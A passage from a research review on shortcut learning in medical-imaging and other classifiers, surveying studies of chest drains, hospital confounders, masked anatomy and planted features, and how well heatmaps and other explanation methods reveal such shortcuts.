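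The heatmaps also don't prove that the model needed the tubes. Harkness and colleagues describe the heatmaps as possible signs of a shortcut, but they did not remove a tube from an image to see whether the prediction changed. They did train new versions of three models on images cropped to the lungs. The new versions performed slightly worse on patients from a hospital trust in Leeds, perhaps because the original models had benefited from annotations near the edge of the image. Cropping could not remove tubes and wires that crossed the chest, and the new versions' heatmaps still highlighted them.

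The errors in this study suggested a different shortcut. Radiographers usually take a chest X-ray from back to front, but they often take it from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand. In the training data, 83% of the COVID-19 images were front-to-back, compared with 65% of the others. The best model raised more false alarms on front-to-back images, and cropping made these false alarms more common. The model may have learned to associate the view with the disease, but patients too ill to stand may also have other lung conditions that resemble COVID-19. The error rates alone are not enough to tell these two explanations apart.

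So the correct predictions drew attention to visible objects, while the errors drew attention to a property of the whole image. This makes sense because a heatmap can mark a tube but has no obvious way to mark the direction from which someone took the X-ray. A table of error rates can show the effect of that direction if the hospital recorded it.

### When a model makes no errors

Several COVID-19 studies came close to the invented case where drain and disease coincide. Early in the pandemic, researchers often took their COVID-19 images from one source and their comparison images from another, so any difference between the sources could serve as a shortcut. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell apart COVID-19 images from a German hospital and NIH images of other pneumonia. Its AUC was 1.00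 on new images from the same two sources but 0.38 on images from other sources.

The first result leaves almost no errors to examine. The second is worse than chance, so whatever distinguished COVID-19 in the training data may have indicated its absence in the new data. The problem persisted even though Ben Ahmed and colleagues had cropped the images to the lung area.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues then trained a model on COVID-19 and pneumonia images from the Valencia region of Spain, where one team had prepared them all in the same way. The AUC fell slightly to 0.96 on familiar sources and rose to 0.63 on unfamiliar ones. Making the sources more alike helped, but the model still lost most of its apparent skill on unfamiliar sources. Extra training on 160 images from two further sources improved the first model's accuracy on those sources. The team used Grad-CAM to check whether that model now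 relied on signs of disease, but the results were inconclusive.

*Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* (October 2026) reports that a model for classifying rare brain diseases made no mistakes on its test images, and cautions that such a result should prompt a search for hidden confounding. The dataset had no patient identifiers, so images of the same patient could have been in both the training and test sets. A model could then do well by recognising the patient.

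The heart MRI study *More slices, less truth* describes the same kind of leak. It reports that studies with randomly chosen test images usually achieve accuracy above 95%, while those that keep each patient's images together achieve 60% to 90%. The model still made some errors in the study's own experiments, and heatmaps of the worst ones always highlighted structures around the heart instead of the heart itself. These errors led the researchers to look at the heatmaps, but the model may also have used those structures when it was right.

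If the model's errors are too few to help, researchers can examine the dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, that property is available as a shortcut. The test found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but in none of the three datasets assembled by medical professionals. The test can find only shortcuts for which somebody has built a network, and a model trained on COVIDx might not use either shortcut.

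### What a change of hospital reveals

Zech and colleagues showed that the hospital alone could predict pneumonia labels. They also trained a model on images from Mount Sinai and NIH. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana, a hospital not included in its training data.

Testing the model on each hospital separately could have revealed much of the problem without the Indiana images. The model's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Recognising the hospital helps a model rank a Mount Sinai patient above an NIH patient, but it cannot help rank two patients from the same hospital, so separate tests remove the benefit of this shortcut and take almost no extra work.

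To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. All five had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and they differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
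| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more unequal the rates, the better the model did at the training hospitals and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. Still, all four unequal training sets produced a significant drop in performance, and the balanced one did not. This experiment comes close to showing cause and effect because the researchers controlled how useful the shortcut was.

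This shortcut would have been hard to identify from a heatmap. Zech and colleagues made heatmaps for their network that recognised hospitals, and some highlighted a metal token that radiographers place beside the patient. But the token was not essential. When they divided each image into 49 regions, on average about 36 were each enough on their own to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. When evidence is spread so widely, a heatmap can highlight nearly everything without showing what the regions have in common.

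Some shortcuts that a model learns from one hospital's images also work on images from other hospitals. Zech and colleagues warned that chest drains and portable X-ray machines might be among them, because doctors in many places use them for the same reasons. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found evidence of this for drains. When they tested their CheXpert-trained model on NIH images, its AUC was 0.81 for patients with drains and 0.66 for patients without. The gap was about twice as large as in the original test.

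The model's score on patients with drains happens to equal its score on the mixed group at home. A developer whose outside test contained only treated patients would have seen no drop in performance, even though the model was now very poor at finding untreated patients.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their COVID-19 models failed in new hospitals, where accuracy fell by half according to the Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington. The researchers then used heatmaps and computer-altered images to look for the cause. But they warned that good results on outside data are not enough to show that a model relies on signs of the disease. A drop in performance on outside data is therefore a useful sign of shortcuts, but a model that shows no drop may still be using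 them.

### Matching patients

Some shortcuts involve information that no radiologist would notice in an image. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays, and it detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They also trained models to predict facts about the patient and the hospital from the same images. The AUC was 1.00 for identifying the scanner and 0.79 for predicting whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority.

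Such facts can help predict a fracture. A doctor who suspects one may order an urgent X-ray, and an emergency department may have its own scanner. To test how much the fracture model depended on these facts, Badgeley and colleagues kept the 207 test images that showed fractures and changed the comparison images. They chose comparison patients who resembled the fracture patients in more and more ways, so that the facts could no longer separate the two groups.

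The model's AUC was 0.77 with randomly chosen comparison patients and 0.76 with patients matched on age and sex. It dropped to 0.67 when the researchers also matched on weight for height, pain and recent falls. When they added hospital variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order, the model could no longer tell patients with fractures from patients without them (AUC 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58).

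This would have been very hard to discover by looking at errors. The model made many, but they had no visible object in common, and the relevant facts were in hospital records. Even someone with the records would have had to consider 19 variables, alone and in combination. Heatmaps would have had the same weakness as with Zech and colleagues' hospital network, because a scanner can leave traces all over an image.

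A model that recognises broken bones should pass the matched test, even though matching replaces ordinary patients with ones who look as though they should have a fracture. When Badgeley and colleagues applied the procedure to another group's hip-fracture model, the one with an AUC of 0.994, its AUC stayed at 0.99. This result is encouraging, but the comparison is not quite fair because fewer variables were available for that model's patients. Matching also cannot rule out a shortcut based on an unrecorded variable.

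A patient's age and a recent fall are both related to the risk of a fracture, so a model is not always wrong to use them. But the doctor already knows them, and if the model's output partly reflects the fall, a doctor who also considers the fall counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combined the model's output with the patient's details in this way, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A model trained on the image and the details together, which could allow for the overlap, reached 0.86.

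### Hiding the anatomy

Another way to detect a shortcut is to cover the part of the image a doctor would need and see whether the model can still make a diagnosis. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks on complete images, on images with the lungs blacked out, and on images showing only the lungs.

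A network trained on chest X-rays with a black rectangle over the lungs still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60. A radiology resident examined X-rays with the lungs covered that contained 35 cases of disease and found only two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The resident also had trouble with some complete images, so this result doesn't prove that the covered images contained no medical evidence. Fluid around the lungs, for example, can extend beyond the rectangle.

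A network trained on images without lungs has to use what remains, so its success shows only that a shortcut is available. Testing networks trained on complete images was more revealing, because they were free to learn from the lungs. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. Precisely cut-out lungs look strange and may have confused the networks, but the result is still worrying. When Sourget and colleagues tested the networks trained without lungs on NIH images, the AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.63, so most of what those networks had learned was specific to PadChest.

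The same study shows how masking can miss a shortcut. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, partly by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the cup, a hollow at the disc's center. With the disc covered, the glaucoma networks did little better than chance under one mask (AUC 0.58) and worse than chance under another (0.44). With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78. We would expect results like these from a network that used the right evidence.

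Sourget and colleagues then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma. The AUC rose to 1.0. This suggests that the network responded to the size of that area, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. SHAP heatmaps highlighted the disc, which a reader would naturally have taken as confirmation that the network worked properly, even though it may have been using the wrong feature of that region.

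On chest X-rays, SHAP worked better when there was a visible object to highlight. It highlighted pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart. Patients with an enlarged heart may be more likely to have a pacemaker, but a pacemaker does not enlarge the heart. In such images, the network also used the heart itself, so a correct prediction can rest on both relevant and spurious evidence. In images without lungs, SHAP highlighted areas near the edges, and the researchers could see no reason for the network to rely on them.

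### Tests on newer models

The drain problem also affects vision-language models, which learn from X-rays together with written reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them on NIH images. Five were better at detecting collapsed lungs when a drain was present. Their scores were 0.09 to 0.30 higher with drains than without, on a measure that rewards finding positive cases with few false alarms and adjusts for how rare those cases are. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, detected collapsed lungs no better than chance in another dataset (AUC 0.45), so its performance had little room to fall without drains.

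In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal responses of MedCLIP, one of the five. The final classifier's AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. This gap of 0.028 is small, but it is weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains, because the researchers divided both the healthy and the ill patients by drain. If everyone in a group has a drain, or no one does, the drain cannot help separate the ill from the healthy. A model that detected only drains would therefore score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap.

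The drain labels were also unreliable. The program that labelled the X-rays without a collapsed lung reported a drain in 46% of the test images, which seems implausibly many. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves and found drains in three that the program had marked as having none. Labels are a common obstacle in this research. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained its own drain detector, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, and discarded every X-ray on which the detector was unsure. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) avoids needing drain labels by having a language model judge which of a network's internal features look spurious.

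Other shortcuts are real medical findings. Many current models learn to predict a dozen or more diseases at once, and diseases often occur together. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that edits real chest X-rays to add or change a finding. Tests with the edited images suggested that leading models may use one finding to predict another that often accompanies it. A radiologist could easily overlook this in a heatmap, because the highlighted area would contain real disease.

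General-purpose AI models can use the text of a question as a shortcut. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on medical questions with and without the accompanying images. Models that scored similarly with the images scored very differently without them. Some questions contain enough text for a doctor to answer them without the image, so a correct answer without it doesn't always indicate a shortcut. But the ordinary scores did not show how differently the models used the images.

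### Which cases reveal which shortcuts

Whether a shortcut shows up in a model's errors depends mainly on how often the shortcut gives the wrong answer in the test data and whether anyone can see or look up what the errors have in common.

| Kind of shortcut | Where researchers can find it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, and wrong for a sizeable group of test patients | Errors, especially when compared with correct predictions | Chest drains |
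| Visible, and usually right | Correct predictions, if the heatmap is faithful and detailed enough | Tubes, annotations and pacemakers |
| Almost always right in the test data | Images from another source | COVID-19 datasets with a separate source for each class |
| Spread across the image or hidden in hospital records | Matched patients, or a separate test for each hospital | Scanners and urgent orders |
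| Outside the relevant anatomy, with no obvious object to notice | Images with the anatomy covered | Surroundings of the lungs in PadChest |
| Inside the relevant anatomy | Images in which researchers alter that anatomy | Size of the optic disc |

The evidence supports explaining a model's correct predictions as well as its errors. Researchers can notice a visible shortcut, such as the drain, in either, but if the shortcut never misleads the model, they can notice it only in correct predictions. Neither would have been enough to reveal the hip-fracture model's dependence on hospital variables, which became clear only after matching.

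These studies may also make shortcuts look easier to find than they are. Researchers noticed drains, tubes and pacemakers partly because people can recognise them on an X-ray, and they could match hip patients only on facts the hospital had recorded. Researchers are less likely to have written about shortcuts that are neither visible nor recorded, so nobody knows how common those are.

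## Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

Researchers often find a shortcut by testing for something they already suspect, such as a model's reliance on chest drains in X-rays. Explanation methods would be more valuable if they could also reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. Two well-known studies encouraged the hope that they could. Other researchers then planted shortcuts in models to measure how often explanations reveal them.

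### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

In "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photos as huskies or wolves. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

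The explanations probably helped, but there was no comparison group, and some students may have thought of snow simply because they looked at the pictures twice. The shortcut was also easy to find, because anyone can recognise snow and the ten pictures included both kinds of error it causes.

The choice of explanations to show people also matters. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people which of two message classifiers would work better on new text. People chose correctly more often when a program picked a varied, representative set of messages to explain than when it picked messages at random. A small random sample can miss a feature that a more varied sample would include.

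### Grouping the heatmaps of a whole class

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, looked for similar behaviour in image classifiers. They compared a neural network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. The two were almost equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above others, was 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

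Lapuschkin and colleagues made heatmaps for both models using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model's layers to divide its output among the input pixels, so that the pixels' values add up to the output. The neural network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's marked the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

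Researchers had first noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, but nobody has time to look through every heatmap for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups:

1. A program makes a heatmap for every picture in the class.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size so that it can compare them quickly.
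3. It groups them by spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest.
4. It uses the eigenvalues, a series of numbers from the clustering calculation, to decide which groups are worth showing. A large jump between two successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups.
5. A person looks at these few groups and works out what each has in common.

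SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for horses. One group marked a horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The remaining two both marked the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

In that case the method only rediscovered a known shortcut, but in the neural network it found a new one. The network needed square pictures, so a program had padded them by repeating the pixels at the edge. In pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the shortcut.

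Explanations can reveal a natural shortcut that nobody suspected. Grouping heatmaps helps because a bright border that may look like a quirk in one heatmap suggests a rule when it appears in a whole group. But SpRAy groups heatmaps by where they are bright, so it would probably miss a shortcut that appears in a different place in each picture. Nobody knows how many shortcuts it missed in PASCAL VOC, because there is no complete list of them.

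### Planting the shortcut first

Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the shortcuts themselves. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted by arthritis severity, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class (the linked class).

Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score is the share of a model's answers that switched to the linked class when they added the feature to images from other classes. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three features and every class. They made heatmaps for both kinds of model and compared them using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak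 similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

The table gives their three measures, with results for simple gradient heatmaps of hand X-rays.

| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known signal** | The spurious model's heatmap of an image with the feature, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the feature | The method finds the feature | 0.65 | 0.21 |
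| **Cause for concern** | The two models' heatmaps of an image without the feature | The heatmap gives no warning | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| **False alarm** | The two models' heatmaps of an image with the feature | The method may blame a feature that the model does not use | 0.51 | 0.48 |

A developer who already suspected that a model relied on the tag could therefore use a heatmap to support that suspicion, and the results for stripes were similar. The blur was much harder to detect with heatmaps. All four heatmap methods scored 0.21 or less on the known-signal measure for hand X-rays, even though the images contained the blur and the models depended on it.

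Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, found the tag best, with a score of 0.81. But it also scored 0.75 on the cause-for-concern measure and 0.68 on the false-alarm measure, which means its heatmaps looked much the same whichever model produced them. Adebayo and colleagues note that earlier research had found methods of this type to be insensitive to a network's later layers.

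### Why images without the feature give no warning

A heatmap divides importance among the parts of one image. If the image has no tag, the heatmap will mark parts of the hand instead. To see the problem, a developer has to choose an image with the tag, make the heatmap for the class linked to the tag, and notice that the tag is the important part.

A cause-for-concern score of 0.37 indicates only weak similarity, so the spurious model's heatmaps did differ from the normal model's. This difference is hard to interpret because separately trained models can produce different heatmaps even when neither uses a shortcut. A developer also usually has no normal model for comparison.

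The other kinds of explanation have the same limitation. Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to test concepts that radiologists rely on to judge a child's age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between normal and spurious models. TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested them as concepts, and it did not reveal the blur even then.

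A related method, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts in advance. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Training-point ranking also requires a suitable test image. If the image has a tag, the training images that most influence a spurious model tend to have tags too. A developer who checks only whether these images belong to the right class might be reassured, because spurious models did better on that check than normal ones.

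A developer who looks at a random sample may be more likely to see a natural shortcut than this experiment assumes, since a model can learn one only if it is in the training data. The copyright tag was on about 20% of the horse pictures, so ten random horse pictures had an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. Random sampling helps less with blur, because a developer could look at a blurred picture without noticing the blur.

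### Why false alarms matter

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal models' heatmaps of tagged images with the ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. On dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps of normal models, which did not use the tag, matched this ideal slightly better than those of models that relied on it, with scores of 0.76 and 0.71.

Suppose that 10 of 100 models rely on a tag, and that a method marks the tag for 9 of them but also for 54 of the other 90. Only 9 of its 63 warnings, or 14%, are correct. A developer who acted on every warning would wrongly reject 54 models, but a developer who learned to ignore the warnings would miss the models that rely on the tag. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) found that some methods are more likely than others to mark features that are not important to the model.

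False alarms do less harm when a developer can check them by editing the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse and the car, than when a paper presents the heatmap itself as proof. A striking picture that seems to show a model using a tag is a selected example, just like a picture of a model that appears to work well, and readers need the same evidence for both.

### Two hundred people look for the shortcut

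Similarity scores do not show whether people would notice a problem, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers using heatmaps, TCAV, influential training images, or predictions alone. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious features and did not tell the other, "blinded" group. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

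| Median rating | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, told | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SmoothGrad heatmaps** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **TCAV** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Influential training images** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Predictions only** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without knowing what kind of problem to look for, participants did not clearly reject the spurious model with any of the explanations. Even among those who knew, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it. TCAV had an advantage because its output can include the feature's name, while people have to recognise the feature in a heatmap themselves.

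Heatmaps and TCAV may have raised some doubts among blinded participants, whose median rating for the spurious model was 3 with either method and 4 with predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that none of the methods worked for blinded participants is therefore slightly too harsh. Participants shown influential training images gave both models a median of 3, which suggests general uncertainty. But a median of 3 would not stop anyone from using a defective model.

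### Information that people cannot see

An explanation might contain evidence of a shortcut even when people don't notice it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by using a classifier in place of a person. They trained models on simple computer-generated shapes, 100 with a planted square, stripe or noise pattern and 100 without it. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict which kind had produced them. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, and guessing would give 0.5.

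The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, with the loss measured in bits,

average loss = 1 − *D*

where *D*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

On a dataset of coloured 3D shapes, the classifier used heatmaps to identify spurious models with at least 98.7% accuracy for all three features. It did almost as well on images that neither contained the feature nor belonged to the linked class, although people could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps. On simpler flat shapes, its accuracy for such images was only 59% to 69%.

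Cardozo and colleagues also showed that similarity scores can mislead. In one test, they replaced the heatmaps with random noise, which contains no information about the model. The cause-for-concern score was 0.996, while the new score was 0.51, correctly indicating that the noise was useless as an explanation.

These results partly answer Adebayo and colleagues, because even on images without the feature, explanations can differ systematically between models with the shortcut and models without it. But the classifier learned the difference from 140 models that the researchers had labelled, and every spurious one had the same planted shortcut. A developer with one model and no suspicion has no such set of labelled models. The explanations do contain information about the shortcut, but nobody can yet use it to find an unknown shortcut with this method.

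### Making sure the model uses the planted feature

Planting a feature does not guarantee that a model will use it. In an earlier experiment, researchers placed dogs and birds on different backgrounds and assumed that a correct heatmap would mark only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on those pictures and found that it could also do well from the animals alone, so a heatmap that marked the dog was not necessarily wrong.

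Zhou, Booth and colleagues (a different group from the genomics researchers) solved this by making the original content useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered every picture that had received one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. A model that was right more than 95% of the time therefore had to be using the alteration. If researchers instead keep each original label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, a model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*.

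The researchers measured the share of a heatmap's total importance that fell inside the altered area, which should have been close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the altered area covered 40% of the picture on average, so randomly assigned importance would have scored about 40%. No method reliably found the less visible alterations, which are the ones a developer most needs help finding.

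The methods were often better at showing that a model had relied on the presence of a watermark than on its absence. The same problem could arise in medicine if a model classifies a patient as healthy because it detects no chest drain. A correct heatmap would then have to mark the empty place where a drain might have been.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest. A model trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate, so it must have used these words. But the words made up 7.9% of the text and received only 8.6% of the model's attention weights, which researchers sometimes treat as explanations. Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend that before a real analysis, developers do a "dry run" in which they train a model that must use a known feature and check whether their chosen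 method finds it.

### Searching without an example of the shortcut

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in image classifiers. For example, a smiley emoji made the main model label images as "bullfrog", and a fork could make it label them as "cicada". Some triggers were small patches, others were natural objects, and others changed the style of the whole picture.

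They first tested 16 heatmap methods on pictures that already contained a trigger patch. Only one method, occlusion, consistently located the patch better than an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the model. Occlusion covers each part of the picture in turn and records how the model's output changes.

They then tested nine feature synthesis methods, which need no picture of the trigger. Most of these methods start from an answer such as "cicada" and adjust an artificial image until the model gives that answer as strongly as possible. If the resulting image looks like a fork, a person may guess that a fork is the trigger. These methods come closer to finding an unsuspected shortcut, because the developer's own pictures may not contain the trigger.

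Casper and colleagues asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers from such images by choosing among eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods beat chance, but none helped people succeed more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. A developer looking for a real shortcut would not have a list of eight options that included the right answer.

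One of their new methods also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. It searches a large collection of natural pictures for ones that change a model's answer when pasted into another picture. Pasting in pictures of cats made a model mistake envelopes for cartons, and pasting in pictures of young children made it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the training data. The examples came from a search of 5,000 pairs of classes, so they show that the method can find natural shortcuts, but not how many it misses.

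### Do planted shortcuts resemble natural ones?

Planted shortcuts are usually simpler and stronger than natural ones. The tag planted by Adebayo and colleagues identified one class, whereas a real chest drain appears with a collapsed lung only some of the time. A model may also use both the drain and the lung. Casper and colleagues warn that models learn planted triggers especially strongly, so finding them may be much easier than finding real faults.

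If planted shortcuts are easier to detect than natural ones, a method that misses a planted tag is unlikely to find subtler natural shortcuts, and a method that finds the tag still needs to be tested on real data. *AttributionLab* (2023) defends fully synthetic tests as a controlled way to examine methods before anyone relies on them, although such tests "may appear primitive" beside real data. A blur like the planted one could also occur in real data, because images from two hospitals can differ in sharpness.

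Some newer tests vary the strength of the shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and adds a patch, background or tint that matches the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, where chance would be 10%. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varies the share of dog pictures that contain a patch, then looks for the shortcut in ship pictures with the same patch. The second test still requires someone to know about the patch. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also maps shortcuts using attributes the researchers already know.

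In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained five classifiers, each on a pair of sounds that naturally occur together. Every applause clip used in training, for example, also contained laughter. Four of the five classifiers learned the shortcut. The liquids classifier depended heavily on women's speech. Its average recall, which gives equal weight to the target sound and all other sounds, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on clips without speech.

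A program searched for the shortcuts without being given a particular sound to look for. It silenced different parts of each clip to find which mattered, and kept only the most important tenth. Six audio models described what remained, and a language model summarised the descriptions of 30 clips per class as a few recurring concepts. Bolaños and colleagues kept a concept if at least three of the six models supported it.

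The method identified three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For birds, it reported only a "continuous sound", although a person could identify the wind by listening to the clips. It did not report a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut, or any of the planted shortcuts for classifiers trained on clean data.

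This is encouraging, because the method combined many explanations and didn't require anyone to suspect a particular shortcut in advance. But five pairs are a small test, and the researchers had made the shortcuts strong by including the extra sound in every training clip of the target class. The lists also included odd concepts, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a dog. Someone would have to decide which concepts were shortcuts, which were real evidence and which were mistakes by the audio models.

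Researchers also look for shortcuts inside the model. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler units, because they can list possible concepts that nobody has named in advance. *BlueGlass* (2025) applied one to an object detector and found a unit that responded to hands. The detector sometimes reported a knife or phone when an image showed a hand but no clear object, so it may have used hands as a shortcut. To identify the unit, a person had to look at the images that activated it most and recognise what they had in common, which would be harder if the shared feature were a slight blur.

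## Do explanations help a program or a person catch wrong predictions?

Someone looking for a shortcut in a model can study many predictions and edit images to test an idea, but a doctor with one patient has to judge whether a single prediction is wrong before anyone knows the right answer. Developers often display a heatmap beside each prediction, hoping the doctor will notice when the model has used the wrong part of the image. A program could also check every heatmap and warn the doctor about suspicious ones.

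### An automatic check at three sites

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether explanations help a program catch wrong predictions. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH chest X-rays, then ran both on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model predicted whether up to 12 findings were present in each X-ray, for a total of 303,768 predictions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the positive predictions were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so a reliable warning would have been very useful.

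A program can't check whether a heatmap marks the disease, because nobody has yet established where the disease is or whether there is any. Chapagai and colleagues therefore measured whether the heatmap concentrates on the chest. They call this anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of the heatmap's total importance that falls on the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 50% of an X-ray and contains 80% of the importance, enrichment is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A heatmap spread evenly over the whole image scores 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image is necessary because hospitals frame their X-rays differently. Without the division, an even heatmap would score 0.7 on an X-ray where the chest fills 70% of the image, and would look more focused than it is.

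The researchers wrote down three hypotheses before analysing the data. They expected heatmaps for the same finding to be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, and heatmaps for wrong flags to be less concentrated than those for right ones. They also expected that adding enrichment would improve a detector of wrong flags that already used the model's confidence.

Chapagai and colleagues' main measure of confidence was the margin, or how far the model's score lies above the threshold for raising a flag. Their detector combined the margin with a check of how much mirroring the X-ray changed the model's output. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients and evaluated it on the other half and at the other sites. In the table, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

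| Model and site | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Confidence detector | Detector with enrichment added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Convolutional, NIH** | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| **Convolutional, Stanford** | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| **Convolutional, Hanoi** | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
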